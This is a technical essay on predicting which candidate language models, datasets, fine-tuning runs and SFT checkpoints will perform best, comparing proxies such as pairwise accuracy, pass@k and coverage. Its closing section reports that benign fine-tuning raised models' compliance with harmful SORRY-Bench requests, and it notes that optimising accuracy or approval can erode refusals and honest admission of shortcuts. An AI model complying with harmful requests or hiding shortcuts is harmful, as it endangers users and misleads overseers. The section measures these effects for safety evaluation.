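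A developer who can test several candidates in full can use the proxy to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by target score. Shortlist recall is the share of trials in which the shortlist contains the best candidate. In the same example, A and B have the lowest loss, and B is the best of the five models, so a shortlist of two eliminates the regret but requires one more full test.

A single pool of candidates gives only one value of regret, which could be due to luck. With 40 past models, a developer can repeatedly draw 20 at random, apply the proxy to each draw, and look at the average regret and the regret in the worst few percent of draws. Recall alone can be misleading when the top models have similar scores, because choosing a model that scores a tenth of a point below the best counts as a failure even though the two are almost equally good.

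### What pairwise accuracy implies

Some studies report pairwise accuracy and others report a correlation, which makes proxies hard to compare. If the proxy and target scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), the ordinary Pearson correlation r determines the pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

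To see why, take two candidates drawn independently. The difference between their proxy scores and the difference between their target scores also have correlation r. After rescaling, these differences behave like the projections of a random direction onto two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(r). The proxy orders the pair wrongly when the projections have opposite signs, which happens with probability arccos(r)/π. Subtracting this probability from one gives the formula.

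Solving for r gives r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). An accuracy of .70 implies a correlation of sin(0.2π), or about .59. Such a proxy accounts for about 35% of the variance in the target scores, less than one might expect from a proxy that is right 70% of the time. An accuracy of .33, close to what Zeng and colleagues found for perplexity, implies a correlation of sin(−0.17π), or about −.51, which is fairly strong but in the wrong direction. The conversion is approximate for real scores, which often cluster or include outliers.

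The same assumption gives an estimate of the regret. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' target scores, and let e_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 1.97 for 25. The best candidate is on average e_n standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's first choice is r times as far above it, so

$$\text{expected regret} = (1-r)\,\sigma\,e_n$$

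With 25 candidates and a standard deviation of 2 points, a model chosen at random scores 3.9 points below the best one on average. Choosing by a proxy with 70% pairwise accuracy reduces this gap to 1.6 points, and 80% accuracy reduces it to about 0.8. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on the resources needed to test more of the candidates in full.

### Random order among the leaders

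A proxy can separate good models from bad ones and still be useless for choosing among the good ones. Suppose a proxy ranks ten models, placing the five weakest in the correct order below the rest but ordering the five strongest at random. Only 10 of the 45 pairs consist of two strong models, and the proxy orders half of those correctly on average, so its expected pairwise accuracy is 89%. Its average Spearman correlation with the true ranking is .88, but its first choice is the best model only one time in five.

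Adding weak models makes the average look even better. If the pool grows to 20 models and the proxy ranks all the new ones correctly, pairwise accuracy rises to 97% and the correlation to .98, but the chance of picking the best model is still one in five.

*RehearsalBench* contains a milder case. Its ranking correlated at .92 with the ranking on real changes, and the same five models led both. But the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth scored within 0.2 of each other. The correlation also depended on two changes at US banks, and fell to .73 without them.

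Leading models often score too close together for a test to separate them. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes pairs of recent models that both answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by one answer. At 95% accuracy, a score on 180 questions has a standard deviation of about three answers from chance alone. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives how much data such comparisons need. As two benchmarks of equal size grow, the disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

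A developer can leave near-ties out of the evaluation. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) computes rank correlation only over differences larger than the measurement noise, because the order of models separated by smaller differences is arbitrary. This tests the proxy more fairly, but the developer still has to choose among the tied models, and can reasonably do so by price or speed. Reporting pairwise accuracy separately for the top third or half of the pool, by target score, is also useful, since the final choice will come from that group.

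### Choosing training data with small models

The largest public test of early predictors concerns training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 text corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion weights, with three random seeds each. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours to train. The full runs used 100 tokens per weight, but most of the repeat runs at smaller sizes stopped at a quarter of the target compute. The quantity to predict was the average score of the one-billion-weight models on ten multiple-choice tests.

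Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million weights ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating a curve fitted to scores at several small sizes. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora by scores at one size. Extrapolation can in principle detect that a corpus that starts behind will overtake another at a larger scale, but the fitted curves were not accurate enough for this to help.

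In the best-known result, small models can predict the winner in more than 80% of pairs on five benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target model's compute. This depends on replacing accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, much as the Olmo team did with its small trial models. The change raised pairwise accuracy on two coding tests from roughly chance to 80%, but predictions on two mathematics tests stayed close to chance. The 0.01% figure also excludes the compute used to check that the proxy works, which required training the large models.

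The target ranking is itself uncertain, because scores from repeated runs of the one-billion-weight models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests for some corpora, so the team averaged three runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models to study which benchmarks are reliable at small scale. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of .79 with pairwise accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone tracked it.

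The ratio is easy to compute because it needs only the small models and a few checkpoints that the developer has already saved. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-weight model, the score on one science test varied by up to 1.7 points, so a comparison based on only the final checkpoint can rank either model first. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging several checkpoints made predictions more reliable. Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark also helped, even when this removed more than half of the questions.

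*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) uses a method named rBridge to get better predictions from very small models. A strong model writes out its reasoning for each test question, and rBridge measures a small model's loss on that text. It multiplies the loss on each token by the strong model's confidence in that token, so steps of the argument count for more than layout and incidental phrases. With small models of 3.7 million to 97.9 million weights, rBridge reached a pairwise accuracy of 80.8% on the 25 corpora. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than the best older metric at the same accuracy. These figures are averages over two fairly easy tests, because the one-billion-weight target models' results were too noisy on harder ones.

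The team suggests using such a proxy in two stages, first with very small models to cut N candidate datasets to k, then with models of about a billion weights to rank those k. If training one model takes C₁ compute in the first stage, C₂ in the second, and C at the target size, the plan takes NC₁ + kC₂ + C instead of NC. With N = 100, k = 10, models of 0.1, 1 and 32 billion weights, and compute proportional to size, the plan needs about one-sixtieth of the compute.

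Koh and colleagues haven't tested the full plan. Its weak point is the first stage's shortlist recall, because a dataset dropped there isn't considered again. Under the normal assumption, a proxy with 80% pairwise accuracy would keep the best of 100 datasets in a shortlist of ten about 85% of the time. If that is too low, a developer can lengthen the shortlist, which adds little to the total cost as long as the target model accounts for most of it.

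### Following an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues extend this idea from a single weighted loss to a library of statistics in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a candidate model a problem and a solution written by an expert, who can be a person or another model, and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token at each point in the solution. The candidate doesn't generate any text, so this takes under five minutes, compared with about two hours for one run of a 100-problem benchmark.

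At each token t, a core metric m_t describes how well the model follows the expert. Examples are whether the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest, and how widely the model spreads its probability (its entropy). A weight w_t determines how much the token counts, for example more if the token is rare or if the model is uncertain. The proxy for a solution of T tokens is the weighted average

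$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} s\,m_t\,w_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t}$$

where s is +1 or −1, so that higher is always better. Averaging over all problems gives the model's score for the task.

Suppose a model's top guess matches the expert on the first, second and fourth tokens of a four-token solution, but not on the third. The unweighted average is 0.75. If the model's entropy at the four tokens is 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, weighting by entropy gives (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/1.0 = 0.4. The score drops because the model missed the token it was least certain about, and such tokens often determine whether a solution is correct.

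Patel and colleagues tested 80 proxies, each pairing one of ten core metrics with one of eight weightings. They used 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They repeatedly set two benchmarks aside, chose or fitted a proxy on the other four with a random 60% of the models, and measured its Spearman correlation on the two unseen benchmarks. The table also gives the results when they chose the proxy in hindsight, using all the benchmark scores.

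| Proxy | Correlation on unseen benchmarks | Correlation with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | .36 | |
| rBridge | .33 | |
| Best single proxy | .54 | .62 |
| Three proxies combined | .78 | **.88** |
| All 80 in a weighted sum | **.81** | |

No single proxy worked well for every task. Even when chosen with hindsight, the best one ranged from .43 on one mathematics benchmark to .81 on one knowledge benchmark. Combining three proxies did much better, probably because they measure different things. The best trio combined the model's uncertainty where it disagreed with the expert, its errors where it was confident, and a deduction for agreeing mainly on common tokens, which almost any model gets right.

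If the scores are roughly normal, correlations of .81 and .36 correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 81% and 62%. The gap between the two columns shows that choosing three proxies with the answers visible added .10 to their correlation. A developer should expect a similar drop on new data for any proxy picked because it did best on the same data.

The test was stricter for tasks than for models, because the final correlations cover all 18 models, including those used for fitting. They therefore probably overstate performance on entirely new models. The amount of past data also matters. With three benchmarks set aside and half of the models used for fitting, the correlation for all 80 proxies was .74. Performance fell sharply when there was only one benchmark to learn from, because nothing then distinguished a generally useful proxy from one that happened to suit that benchmark.

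The team also tried the library on the 25 corpora. The best proxy was how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely tokens, with common tokens weighted more heavily. It reached a pairwise accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy. But the team picked this proxy as the best of 80 on those same corpora, so its accuracy is probably overstated. In the best trio for ranking finished models, only this statistic has a negative weight.

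### When the candidates change

rBridge ordered 81% of pairs correctly when the candidates were corpora, but had a correlation of only .33 across families of finished models. Both results can be right. In the first test, models of one design differ only in their data. In the second they also differ in size, tokenizer and later training, and all of these can change the loss on an expert's solution without changing the final score to match.

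A proxy's measured accuracy also depends on how much the candidates' target scores vary. Suppose that a proxy equals the target score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. In a varied pool whose target scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is .96 and the pairwise accuracy is 91%. In a pool of similar models with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same proxy has a correlation of .45 and a pairwise accuracy of 65%. A developer who validated the proxy on the first pool and used it on the second would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

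A predictor tested on a small pool of candidates can look just as convincing. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five training configurations on a model with half a billion weights and on one with 7 billion, and found a Spearman correlation of .90. With five candidates, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. A random ordering would agree at least this well about 4% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be chance, but five configurations cover few of the possible settings. The study also found that learning rates above 0.000005 could look promising on the small model but cause the large one to overfit. A search that includes high learning rates could therefore select the configurations on which the proxy fails.

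A downstream scaling law, a curve that predicts a large model's task score from the pre-training losses of smaller ones, can be unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

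The choice of held-out text could also reverse a comparison. On a test of conversational question answering, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training corpora looked better at a given loss. Trends could differ with the experimental setup too. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both projects Lourie and colleagues drew on, three followed different trends in the two. Performance on one test of common sense improved steadily in one project but went up and down in the other, which had used fewer answer choices.

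This evidence comes from only two projects, and better curve-fitting methods may improve the results. It also concerns the shape of the curve, and a proxy can rank models correctly without following a smooth one. Still, a developer who wants to extrapolate should first plot the task's scores and check that they follow a trend. Patel and colleagues ran such a check on a single 7-billion-weight model, predicting its final scores on ten tests from the first 6% of its training. On average, their proxies had less than half the error of predictions based on loss or compute, but they gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests.

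Validation on past candidates also can't show how a proxy will hold up once an automated search starts to optimise it.

### Screening fine-tuning runs

An early predictor can help a developer identify fine-tuning runs that are not worth finishing, even if it can't pick the best run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes such a predictor for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each candidate run is defined by a dataset and training settings. The system computes 14 features of the dataset, such as its size and the share of near-duplicates, then trains for 100 steps and records ten more features, such as how steadily the loss falls. A model built from decision trees uses these 24 features to predict the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

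The team did more than 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs and kept 370 for testing. On those, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score. Predictions made by extrapolating the loss from the same 100 steps had a correlation of .90 with the final scores, but only a third of them were within 3 points. The runs varied so much in quality that even a crude method could produce a high correlation.

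The developer sets a threshold and finishes only the runs with a predicted score above it. In the table, a run is successful if its true score is above the same threshold. The third column is recall, the share of successful runs that the developer would finish.

| Threshold | Compute saved | Successes kept | Runs sent to full training | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.6% | 96.0% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
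| 55% | 58.4% | 94.5% | 36.1% | 38.2% |
| 60% | 67.4% | 91.3% | 27.6% | 30.3% |
| 65% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| 70% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

At a threshold of 55%, the screen saves more than half of the compute and discards about one in 18 successful runs. It does worse at 70%, where it discards about one in six of the very best runs, and only about 28% of the runs it keeps score above 70%. A developer who wants any good model can use a high threshold, but one who wants the single best model should set a lower threshold and finish more runs.

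The predictor does not transfer unchanged to other models. Luo and colleagues trained new versions for two other base models, using 400 and 450 runs, and the errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points. All the main experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the predictor may behave differently when fine-tuning updates all the model's weights.

The saving also has to make up for the runs used to build the screen. If screening saves 58.4% of a run per candidate, a developer who carried out 1,300 runs only to build the screen would have to screen about 2,200 more candidates before seeing a net saving. The method therefore suits a team that constantly fine-tunes the same base model and already has records of its past runs.

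## Choosing a fine-tuned model that will go on to reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer usually takes the checkpoint with the best benchmark score and starts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) from it. This assumes that the checkpoint that scores highest before RLVR will also score highest after it. The assumption is convenient for companies where separate teams handle SFT and RLVR, because the SFT team can improve its score without waiting for RLVR results. But if the final model disappoints, it is hard to tell whether RLVR or the starting checkpoint is at fault.

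In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights, using more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3 on mathematics solutions, varying how many solutions they used, which ones, and for how many epochs (passes through the same data). They then trained the models with RLVR and compared their average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after.

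In one setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score (R² = .43), a correlation of about .66. If the scores are roughly normal, the model with the higher SFT score would also have the higher final score in about 73% of pairs. The SFT score therefore helps predict the final score, but some ways of raising it do little for the final model or even harm it.

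### Repeated examples and short examples

Training on the same examples again can raise a model's SFT score. Mistral's SFT score rose for four epochs, but training beyond two epochs did not improve its score after reinforcement learning. In a comparison of Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, a model trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning.

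Some repetition is still useful. With SFT compute fixed, Kang and colleagues usually got better results from two epochs on half the examples than from one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has to find the point at which repetition starts to do harm, rather than ban it.

Training on the shortest solutions also raises the SFT score quickly. These solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily, but they contain less of the difficult reasoning it will need later. Llama and Mistral models trained on short solutions improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random selection, but scored much lower after reinforcement learning. Methods that select SFT data for being easy or natural for the model could have the same problem.

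Whether a higher SFT score leads to a higher final score also depends on the base model. With more SFT examples, Mistral scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3's SFT score also rose substantially, but its final score hardly moved, and fell with repeated epochs. After reinforcement learning, some fine-tuned Qwen3 models scored lower than the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The best Qwen3 result came from training on a mixture of the longest and shortest solutions.

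### Why reinforcement learning needs variety

Kang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method. Each update works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
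4. Training makes answers with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight are right. Let p be the chance that one sampled answer is correct and g the size of the group. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the probability that a group provides no signal as

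$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

With eight answers per problem, the chance that all of them are wrong is 17% for a problem that the model solves one time in five, and 85% for one that it solves one time in fifty. A problem that the model never solves provides no signal.

SFT can push problems into this last category. It keeps raising the probability of the example solutions even when the model can already produce them, which lowers the probability of other answers. Accuracy rises on problems where the favoured approach works, but where it fails, the model becomes less likely to try an alternative that would have succeeded. The average score can therefore go up even though reinforcement learning can use fewer of the problems.

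*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the extreme case by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that gave the quotation a reasonable probability at the start learned to produce it, but those that never sampled it received no reward and never learned it.

### Measuring variety with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

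Since p_i is unknown, developers sample n answers to the problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. The unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs don't include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is .5. Substituting c/n for p_i would give .44, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

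The ranking of two models can depend on k. In a hypothetical test of ten problems, Model A solves four 90% of the time and never solves the other six. Model B solves the same four 60% of the time and the other six 5% of the time.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | **36%** | 27% |
| Pass@8 | 40% | **60%** |
| Pass@64 | 40% | **98%** |
| Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | 23% | **59%** |

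A developer who selects by accuracy would choose A, but B gives reinforcement learning a training signal on all ten problems. B still might not finish ahead, because it starts with lower accuracy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found a similar pattern in a real 4-billion-weight model. After 2 epochs of SFT, it scored 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt and 30.5% with several. After 32 epochs, it scored slightly higher with one attempt (15.8%) but lower with several (27.0%). Reinforcement learning then improved the 32-epoch checkpoint much less than the 2-epoch one. Stopping SFT too early doesn't help either, since a less-trained checkpoint scored only 9.7% with one attempt and 23.4% with several.

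Reinforcement learning can itself reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), it raised the accuracy of two 1.7-billion-parameter models but left their pass@256 scores at .483 and .475, below the base model's .512. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view of such results, that reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes reliable.

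That view is probably too narrow, because what reinforcement learning can add depends partly on the SFT that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reproduced the loss when SFT came first, with pass@1 rising and pass@32 falling on grade-school mathematics. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the same pre-trained checkpoint, both measures rose.

### How well pass@k predicts the final ranking

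Kang and colleagues compared accuracy after SFT with two other proxies, pass@64 (estimated from 256 answers per problem) and loss on held-out SFT examples. As SFT continued, held-out loss eventually rose while accuracy was still improving, which is a sign of overfitting. The table gives each proxy's rank correlation with the final score.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
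|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | .75 | .94 | **.95** |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | .78 | .90 | **.92** |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | .69 | n/a | **.94** |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | .70 | n/a | **.98** |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because the models were trained on different data, so their losses are hard to compare, as with pre-training mixtures. Pass@64 avoids this problem because it scores the model's own answers.

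These correlations are high, but each comes from a pool of only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. The final scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each SFT recipe and reported the best result. The team left Qwen3 out of the table because its final scores were so close together. The proxies were therefore not tested on the model whose SFT score was least informative.

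### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theory of why pass@k can be more useful than loss. A model has good coverage if it gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. To define this, let π be the distribution of answers y to a question x in the training data, which the theory assumes includes good ones, and let π̂ be the model's distribution. The coverage profile is

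$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This metric is the share of answers in the data that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, where N is the number of samples a developer can draw. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.1% under the model, the ratio is 100, so the answer counts as missed at N = 64 but covered at N = 128.

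A model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by the average logarithm of the same ratio, and this average can be low even when the model misses part of the distribution. Suppose that model C closely matches the data on 95% of answers but makes the other 5% about 22,000 times too unlikely. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so those answers add only about 0.5 to its cross-entropy. Model D puts most of its probability on bad answers, which makes every good answer 7.4 times too unlikely and adds about 2. C therefore has the lower cross-entropy, but with N = 64 it misses 5% of the good answers, while D misses none.

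The difference grows with answer length. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over an answer of 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile is at most the excess divided by ln(N/e). For an excess of 10 and N = 64, this limit is about 3.2. The coverage profile is a share and can't exceed 1, so the limit is useless here, and the model's coverage may still be good. Cross-entropy can even be infinite if the model gives zero probability to one very rare answer, although this hardly affects coverage.

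The team proves that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the success rate of best-of-N sampling is pass@N. They also prove that a model with the best possible fit to its training data gains coverage faster than its cross-entropy would suggest, with little or no penalty for longer answers in the cases they analyse. The second proof assumes that a model of the chosen type could match the data exactly. For plain gradient descent, the guarantee gets worse as answers get longer.

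The experiments used small models that learn to find paths through graphs. Cross-entropy improved throughout training, but coverage could get worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better than cross-entropy did when N was large.

The theory does not prove that the checkpoint with the best coverage will be best after reinforcement learning. Best-of-N always samples from the same model, while reinforcement learning samples from one that changes with every update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the initial coverage lasts. An initially available good answer could become too rare to sample before training reinforces it.

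### Evidence from code and other tasks

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, tested the idea by deliberately changing coverage. During SFT, their method skips the examples on which the model's loss has fallen most since the start, so training concentrates on those to which the model still assigns low probability. They applied it to the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, then ran the same reinforcement learning from the standard and filtered checkpoints. The table shows the results on a set of short programming problems for three SFT datasets, with the standard score first in each pair.

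| SFT dataset | Pass@1 before | Pass@16 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | **53.0** / 51.4 | 74.7 / **78.8** | 69.6 / **73.5** |
| Magicoder | **55.4** / 54.6 | 75.3 / **78.7** | 70.5 / **73.2** |
| OpenCodeInstruct | **58.3** / 55.8 | 81.2 / **82.4** | 74.7 / **76.3** |

Choosing by pass@16 would have led to the right checkpoint all three times, and choosing by accuracy to the wrong one. In two other comparisons, both on mathematics, the filtered checkpoint was already slightly ahead on accuracy and stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a correlation across recipes because the two checkpoints in each pair differ only in the filtering, though filtering may have changed something besides coverage.

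There is some evidence at a larger scale. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used pass@k and answer length to choose among SFT checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model that can call software tools. Reinforcement learning was stable from the chosen checkpoint, at epoch 8, but eventually collapsed from the checkpoints at epochs 1 and 16, even though the epoch-16 checkpoint had higher accuracy than the chosen one.

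Pass@k can also fail. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. Longer SFT raised accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. A separate evaluation with 128 answers per problem showed a much smaller gap, 59.7% against 55.3%, and the epoch-1.9 checkpoint did best at 64.3%. Before reinforcement learning, pass@10 was highest for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, so choosing by pass@10 would have led to the same mistake as choosing by accuracy. Pass@64 varied by only 3.5 points across the checkpoints.

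In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, accuracy fell to 2% by step 200 of reinforcement learning, a level at which most groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Aphale and Liu attribute the drop to low entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on very few next tokens. Entropy before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of .69 with the best pass@10 during it.

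Entropy does not reliably replace pass@k. When the same team raised the entropy of the 5.8-epoch checkpoint by training it to give every token a little probability, its best pass@10 dropped to 21.4%. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, compared ordinary SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores each token of the student's own answers. Checkpoints from the two methods had similar accuracy and overlapping entropy, but after 260 steps of reinforcement learning, every distilled model scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and every SFT model between 33.4% and 36.8%.

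The most accurate checkpoint is sometimes the right one to choose. Among the distilled checkpoints that Acikgoz and colleagues tested, it gave the best final model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that checkpoints with stronger SFT scores generally stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu saw no reversal like Qwen's on a 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek coding model. That model solved at least 35% of problems on a single attempt, so few groups lacked signal, and all its checkpoints finished within about four points of each other. Accuracy is most misleading when the candidates' training data differed in variety or in how much it was repeated, and when many of the problems are still hard for the model.

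### A selection procedure

A developer can combine these measurements as follows:

1. Save several checkpoints during SFT, including some from before the accuracy peak.
2. Among candidates trained on the same data, drop any that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another.
3. Sample many answers from each remaining candidate, on problems like those in the reinforcement learning stage, and rank the candidates by pass@k at a large k.
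4. Start reinforcement learning from the top candidate and at least one that differs from it, such as an earlier checkpoint or the most accurate one, and choose by final score.

Kang and colleagues recommend filtering candidates by loss and ranking them by pass@k. Carrying a second candidate forward protects against failures that appear only during training, as with the Qwen coding model. A slow start alone is a poor reason to drop one of the two runs, because the filtered checkpoints in Malladi and colleagues' experiments began with lower rewards and later overtook the standard ones.

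Malladi and colleagues suggest setting k close to the number of answers that reinforcement learning will sample per problem, while Kang and colleagues used 64 when sampling 16 per problem. If nearly every candidate scores above 90%, as in the Qwen case, pass@k does little to distinguish them, and harder problems would make a better test. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable because 64 random guesses among four options almost always include the right one.

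The sampling settings used to evaluate a model should match those of the later training. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, 21.6% of a 4-billion-parameter base model's answers ran past the length limit, compared with 1.2% after reinforcement learning. The base model's pass@256 therefore partly reflected overlong answers rather than an inability to solve the problems.

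Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, from models with 12 billion weights or fewer, and from GRPO or close variants. Results could differ for much larger models, other algorithms, and tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since 256 answers per problem on a 500-problem test means 128,000 answers from each candidate. This can still be worthwhile when a single reinforcement learning run takes up to five days on eight GPUs, as it did for Kang and colleagues.

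Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that doesn't require sampling. For each pair of checkpoints, the developer counts the held-out examples to which one gives at least N times as much probability as the other. A checkpoint's score is the highest count any rival gets against it, and the lowest score wins. On the graph task, the tournament selected checkpoints with higher pass@N than cross-entropy did, but they did not test it on large language model checkpoints that would go on to reinforcement learning.

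## Measuring behaviour when training targets accuracy or approval

Accuracy and pass@k measure whether a model can produce a correct answer, not whether it refuses a dangerous request, tells a user something unwelcome, or admits to taking a shortcut. These behaviours can get worse while the metric that training optimises improves, whether that metric is task accuracy, a reward model's score or user approval. Each of these metrics can mislead a developer in a different way.

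### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a general model on examples from their own field, which can change how it handles dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this effect in two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each on 14,624 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained for five epochs, saving a checkpoint after each, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

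They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, spread across 44 categories. A separate model judges whether each answer gives substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that do. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models on both datasets, and further epochs raised it more or left it at the higher level. A developer who looked only at task accuracy or fine-tuning loss would not have noticed the increase.

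A control experiment suggests that the content of the examples matters more than the fine-tuning procedure. The team had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness scores were much lower than after fine-tuning on human-written answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe than before fine-tuning by the end.

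Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to fine-tuning alone. Whether a model becomes more or less safe depends on the model and the service, so a developer has to measure the change for each candidate.

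### How much safety scores vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same recipe could give quite different scores. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed. A single model's score also changed when the team repeated the test with randomly sampled answers, and the fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. One fine-tuned model refused a hateful request on one attempt and complied on another.

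By a rough calculation, if one candidate is really 5 points safer than another, this much variation would make a single run of each rank them wrongly about 18% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of five runs are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart, so a range of 9 points implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The difference between two candidates with one run each then has a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Averaging five runs of each would reduce the chance of a wrong ranking to about 2%. Most of the recipes in the study varied less than this one, so these figures are close to a worst case.

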